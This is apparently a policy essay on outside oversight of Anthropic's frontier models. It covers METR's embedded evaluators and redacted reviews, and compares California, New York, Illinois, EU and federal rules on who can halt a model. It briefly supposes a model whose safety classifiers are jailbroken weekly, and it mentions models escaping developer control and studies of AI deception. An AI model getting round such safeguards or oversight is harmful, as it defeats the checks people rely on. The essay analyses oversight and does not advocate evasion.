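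The August report shows how much a reviewer can learn from the private version. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

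METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true on that measure, but it could easily leave readers thinking that Anthropic was well below the threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference.

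Anthropic made its announcement about the threshold five days after this review, which suggests that the review had some influence. But Anthropic may have been about to change its finding anyway. On the day METR published, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

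### Six outsiders with staff access

In mid-October, the terms for outside reviewers were under negotiation across the industry. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing the loss of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and reviewers could disclose redactions and limits on their access.

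Anthropic announced its new arrangement the next day. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, six METR employees work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

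METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside reviewers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

| Reviewer | What they can see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| First tier, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Must approve publication |
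| Second tier | More information | No approval needed; can require redactions, which the reviewer can dispute |
| Third tier, so far only METR | Nearly what an employee can see | Similar to the second tier |
| Compulsory reviewer under version 3.4 | Almost the whole Risk Report | No approval needed; confidential information stays secret |

A favourable first-tier review is less informative because reviewers need Anthropic's approval to publish. If no criticism is published, readers cannot tell whether reviewers had any. Suppose ten reviewers examine Anthropic's safeguards and three are critical. If the company blocks two of the critical reviews, the public sees one critical review out of eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%. There is no public sign that Anthropic has blocked SecureBio, and the company says it will consider giving the group more access and freedom to publish after the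 current review.

METR's access also has limits, and news reports describe them differently. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as material Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its publications. This matters because METR can object to a redaction if it knows what was removed, but it cannot assess material that Anthropic never lets it see.

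### Work published since the announcement

METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report in the three weeks after the announcement, but neither shows how the new arrangement works. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is dated 20 October and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

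The second was part of the 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. McCandlish says this work began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it. METR saw much more than the Risk Report. thezvi quotes METR's account of about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also declined to provide a small number of items. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently to explain the data. As more detail arrived, METR changed its mind several times about possible obstacles to faster progress, a chance to correct early mistakes that someone reading only a finished report would not have had.

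The public saw much less. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic redacted it heavily, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives METR's highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would show others how to achieve it and so increase the danger. This is a serious argument, because the best evidence of how AI speeds up research may also help a competitor do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also say this, and McCandlish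 openly gives commercial sensitivity as one of his reasons.

The new terms may not reduce redactions by much. Anthropic says future redactions will be narrowly defined, and it cannot use them to hide a conclusion. But if the definition covers anything that would help a competitor build models faster, METR's next report on this subject could have just as many gaps.

### How much a favourable review is worth

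Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the announcement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

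Krell is probably right that six people cannot check everything, but they can still be useful. Their usefulness depends on how many inadequate safeguards they would miss. Suppose a model's safeguards have ten parts, and that inadequate safeguards always have one serious fault, equally likely to be in any part. If the team has time to examine four parts and recognises any fault there, it will catch 40% of inadequate safeguards and approve the other 60%.

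Suppose the team reviews 100 sets of safeguards, of which 80 are good and 20 are inadequate. It passes 95% of the good ones, or 76, and 60% of the inadequate ones, or 12. Of the 88 that pass, 12 are inadequate, so a pass lowers the chance that the safeguards are inadequate from 20% to 13.6%, which is only mildly reassuring.

If the team could examine eight parts, it would pass only 20% of the inadequate safeguards, or 4 sets. The chance that a set it passed was inadequate would then be 4 in 80, or 5%. Recognising good safeguards more reliably would help much less. If the team examined only four parts but never failed a good set, that chance would fall only from 13.6% to 13%.

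A reader would learn much more from a failure. The team with time for four parts fails 8 inadequate sets and 4 good ones, so a failed set has a two-in-three chance of being inadequate. That is reason enough to look again before a release, even though the reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

The team could do better than these numbers if it chose the riskiest parts first, or worse if Anthropic steered it towards the parts it was proudest of, which is a good reason for evaluators to choose their own questions. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This should help, because an engineer who worries about a classifier could tell the evaluators where to look.

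### What makes a reviewer independent

Anthropic chooses its reviewers, just as the factories in the Gujarat trial chose their auditors under the arrangement that produced so many false reports. Unlike those auditors, METR does not take payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

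Losing access might still hurt METR, because its reputation depends partly on seeing things that other researchers cannot, and AI companies give it free use of their models. A reviewer in this position might soften a criticism so that it is invited back. METR's record is some evidence against this. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than before. But a company could treat one critical reviewer well and choose gentler ones for other reviews, so it would be better if someone other than the company assigned the reviewers.

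Good terms also have to cover what employees say in private. On 16 November, OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. News accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no similar restriction on interviews.

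Publishing the evidence also helps readers judge the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives her personal view that outside groups should produce far more evidence about the danger of losing control of AI, because companies' current claims are too vague to confirm or refute. For example, Anthropic attaches no number to "low" risk. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence also lets competitors copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who would not profit from faster development.

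Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. The November study fell much further short of her standard. Readers cannot see why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so they still have to trust its judgement.

A second team of reviewers could reduce the need for trust without helping competitors. Anthropic could let the team read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed with METR. If the two teams disagreed, the public would at least learn that the hidden evidence was open to dispute. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so disagreement would not be surprising.

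Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, though. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later that year they probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but Anthropic can reasonably ask how well an outside group would protect secrets that a state might want to steal.

### Publishing an objection and stopping a model

Suppose METR's embedded team examines Model X three weeks before its release. The evaluators see the same test results as Anthropic's staff, interview the engineer, and conclude that a biology graduate could use one of the weekly jailbreaks before anyone fixes it. They can raise this with Amodei and the RSO before those two approve anything, whereas a compulsory reviewer would receive the Risk Report only after Amodei and the RSO had approved it. A good argument at this stage might delay the release.

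If it is not, METR can publish its report. Anthropic cannot veto the report, though it may remove details of the jailbreak. Customers might then wait, journalists would ask questions, and the directors and trustees would find it harder to stay silent. But Amodei and the RSO could still release Model X on the planned day.

The largest difference between METR's team and bank examiners is that examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank does not choose that authority. METR has no such authority behind it, and Anthropic set up the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it. METR is freer to speak, though, because examiners usually have to keep their findings about a bank confidential.

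METR has already published a clear disagreement, with no known effect on a release. A month after METR rejected the February argument for the second time, Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic did not have to answer the objection first, though the release did not directly reject METR's advice, because the review did not cover that model.

Anthropic could let evaluators delay a release for a limited time and still make the final decision itself. For example, an objection from METR could hold back Model X for 14 days while the Board considered it and voted. In the illustration above, reviewers wrongly fail 5% of good safeguards, so this rule would delay a release with good safeguards by an average of 0.7 days. The directors could overrule METR, but they would have to do so before anyone could use the model. At present, METR's objection could be published on the same day Model X is released.

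## What the law requires and who can enforce it

METR can object to the release of Model X, but only somebody with legal authority could forbid it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models, the most advanced kind. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, but all three let the developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The European Union's executive, the Commission, can restrict a model even if the developer considers it safe.

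### California: a company must follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but the law does not define adequacy.

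A company can therefore comply while its safeguards are weak. Suppose Anthropic promises in its framework that senior staff will review the classifiers before each release. They review Model X's classifiers, note that testers find a jailbreak every week, and approve the release anyway. Anthropic has kept its promise, but the biology graduate can still get help. If Anthropic had instead promised to release no model whose classifiers skilled testers could beat in under 40 hours, the same release might well break the law. SB 53 makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one.

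A developer can also rewrite its framework without permission. It must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders might learn of a weaker rule only after the company has released a model under it. Because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not breach this part of the law unless that framework contains the same promise.

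The ban on false statements probably reaches further, because it covers anything materially false or misleading that a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, which should include Risk Reports. Anthropic could not claim that nobody had found a jailbreak in Model X if someone had. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. For example, Anthropic's February report left out the contractors whose classifiers were off, and a court would have to decide whether missing that setting for nine months was reasonable. This rule gives the engineer who thinks Model X is unsafe some help if the company misreports her tests, but none if it reports them accurately and draws a conclusion she thinks is wrong.

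*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, and the section does not provide for an order to stop.

### New York: the ban that did not survive

New York nearly enacted a much stronger law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

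Under that version, a judge could have overruled Anthropic's opinion of its own safeguards. The attorney general could have presented the weekly jailbreaks as evidence and asked the judge to block Model X. Training would have continued, because the Act's definition of deployment excluded it.

The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the Act's whole text before the Act took effect. The final version (New York State Senate, 2026) contains neither the ban nor the injunction. It follows California's law closely, often word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

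These are small sums for the companies concerned. The Act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that, or about 18 hours of sales. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million from each day of an early release would have little financial reason to wait, although a lawsuit might hurt its reputation more than the fine would.

The final Act contains one rule that forbids a company to operate a model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share of the regulator's costs and filed a current disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. Anthropic could therefore lose the right to run Model X in New York, and face a penalty of $1,000 a day, if it failed to file the statement. It would not lose that right for releasing the model with poor classifiers.

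The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. Under the earlier text, the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of the company's controls was reportable if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, a theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Anthropic might not have to tell the state if a thief had copied Model X's weights but not yet used them. The contractors' missing classifiers could well have been reportable under the earlier text, but probably would not be under the final one, since nobody is known to have been harmed.

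New York gains a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers must send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report critical incidents to it within 72 hours. The office can pass this information to the attorney general and add reporting requirements. It could therefore learn about a danger before the public does, but it would need authority from another law to stop the model.

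### Illinois: audits of compliance

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on frameworks and audits start a year later.

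The auditors must be independent, with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that the auditors' annual reports must evaluate "substantial compliance with the Act" and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

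The audit, like the yearly outside review of Anthropic's compliance with its own policy, would mostly test procedure. It would assess the quality of the safeguards only where the framework contained a promise about quality. For instance, to check a promise that new classifiers are at least as robust as the old ones, an auditor would have to compare them or examine someone else's comparison.

The work on internal controls may be more valuable. An auditor who asked Anthropic to show that its classifiers were running for every group of users might have found the contractors' setting in much less than 11 months. That depends on how deeply auditors look, and no company has to undergo such an audit before 2028.

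Illinois also protects employees who report violations of the Act in good faith, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An unfavourable audit does not stop a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of the same size as New York's, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given companies a financial reason to meet an outside standard, but a certifier could not have blocked a release by refusing certification. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, which could help expose bad ones but would not set a standard for safeguards.

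### The European Union: a developer's judgement that the Commission can override

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all make developers assess and disclose their own risks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed.

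Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it decides that the risk is acceptable. This closely resembles Anthropic's old pause rule and has the same weakness, because the company itself would have to decide that its model was too risky.

The European Commission can disagree with a developer's judgement that its safeguards are adequate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the model. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever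 is higher.

So if the Commission's experts reproduced Model X's weekly jailbreaks, Anthropic's favourable finding would not settle the matter. But Anthropic does not need the Commission's approval before a release, and the experts might take months to reach a conclusion. A restriction would apply only to the European market, so Anthropic could continue to sell Model X to Americans, use it for research in San Francisco and train its successor.

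### Washington: a voluntary accord and competing bills

The US government showed that it can stop a model when it forced the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but it has no settled procedure to replace such interventions. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face criticism but no legal penalty.

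Several bills would go further, though some would also override state laws. A June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed to do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

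Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays Politico's account of it. Under the draft, the government could stop the release or deployment of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it.

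The draft would probably have left Model X on sale. A biology graduate who can find a new jailbreak every week is a continuing danger, but a judge might not call any particular attack imminent until somebody had started planning it. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, including much of what Illinois had just passed.

Developers could have paid their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the result. A company could still have chosen evaluators known for leniency, as the Gujarat factories could. Evaluators would at least have had to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

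The draft was much weaker than what Anthropic had asked for in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework in which a government agency could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic also said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out.

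Mowshowitz complains in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The post also quotes a partial defence from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, who thought the draft weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act but noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down models. This is a fair concern, especially for Anthropic, which the administration had barred from Pentagon contracts in February. It is a good reason to let a judge review a decision to shut down a model, but a much weaker reason to make the judge wait until the danger is imminent.

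The midterm elections have changed what Congress might pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. It cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less stringent state laws, and would require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Overturning a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any law that Trump opposes would need a good deal of Republican support.

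### What Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei proposed much stronger rules than those in the October draft. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it. Most importantly, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, after a defined administrative process (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). None of the US state laws gives the government this power over training or internal use.

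Under the proposals in Amodei's September essay, embedded evaluators would become compulsory. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Depending on who set the thresholds, that could amount to the old pause rule, but with someone other than Anthropic judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

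Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules, a position Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Under this proposal, states could be stricter in most areas, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The speed limit would apply to AI that helps build its own successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants to turn Anthropic's 14-day wait into a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to keep progress from accelerating dramatically.

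Whether he is right depends on how much each model speeds up research. Suppose a company trains a frontier model every eight weeks. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would always be at least one model behind. If each model makes research 10% faster than the last, the wait slows them by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 14%. If each model doubles the speed of research, the same waits slow them by about 52% and 65%. The limit would slow research only a little at first, and much more if self-improvement accelerated, which is when Amodei thinks it is needed. But research could still accelerate from one model to the next, so Yoon's objection still applies unless the agency keeps extending the wait.

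Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that case-by-case regulation can work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They worry that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". How serious this problem is depends on who bears the burden of proof. An ambiguous laboratory trial would hold Model X back if the developer had to show that the risk was acceptable, but not if the government had to show that it was unacceptable. The summaries of Amodei's outline suggest that the burden would fall on the government. Anthropic has long struggled to prove anything either way about biological risk, which suggests that the choice of who bears the burden could decide many cases.

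Other critics distrust the people who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that officials would hold a kill switch and nobody would control the officials, while large companies would write rules that kept out smaller competitors. Hot Air argues that the evaluators would come from a network with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It greatly overstates those ties by describing the whole network as under Anthropic's control, but the field is small enough that strict conflict-of-interest rules would matter. Courts could review the officials' decisions, and exempting small developers would partly address the complaint about competitors.

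Bullock likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, noting that the only federal bill it has supported, the October draft, contained few of them. Amodei has promised to make the new proposals one of his top priorities. To test that, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. That pause would not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular model's safeguards.

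| Instrument | Who decides whether safeguards are adequate | Standard | Power to halt | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Its own framework | None; fines | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Its own framework | None over safeguards; fines | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; auditors check compliance | The Act and the developer's framework | None; fines | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
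| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, but the Commission can overrule it | Acceptable systemic risk | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | The developer, with an outside auditor | Voluntary controls | None | Signed 29 September 2026; not binding |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release and deployment | Not law |
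| Amodei's November outline | The government | Unacceptable risk | Release, training and internal use | Not law |
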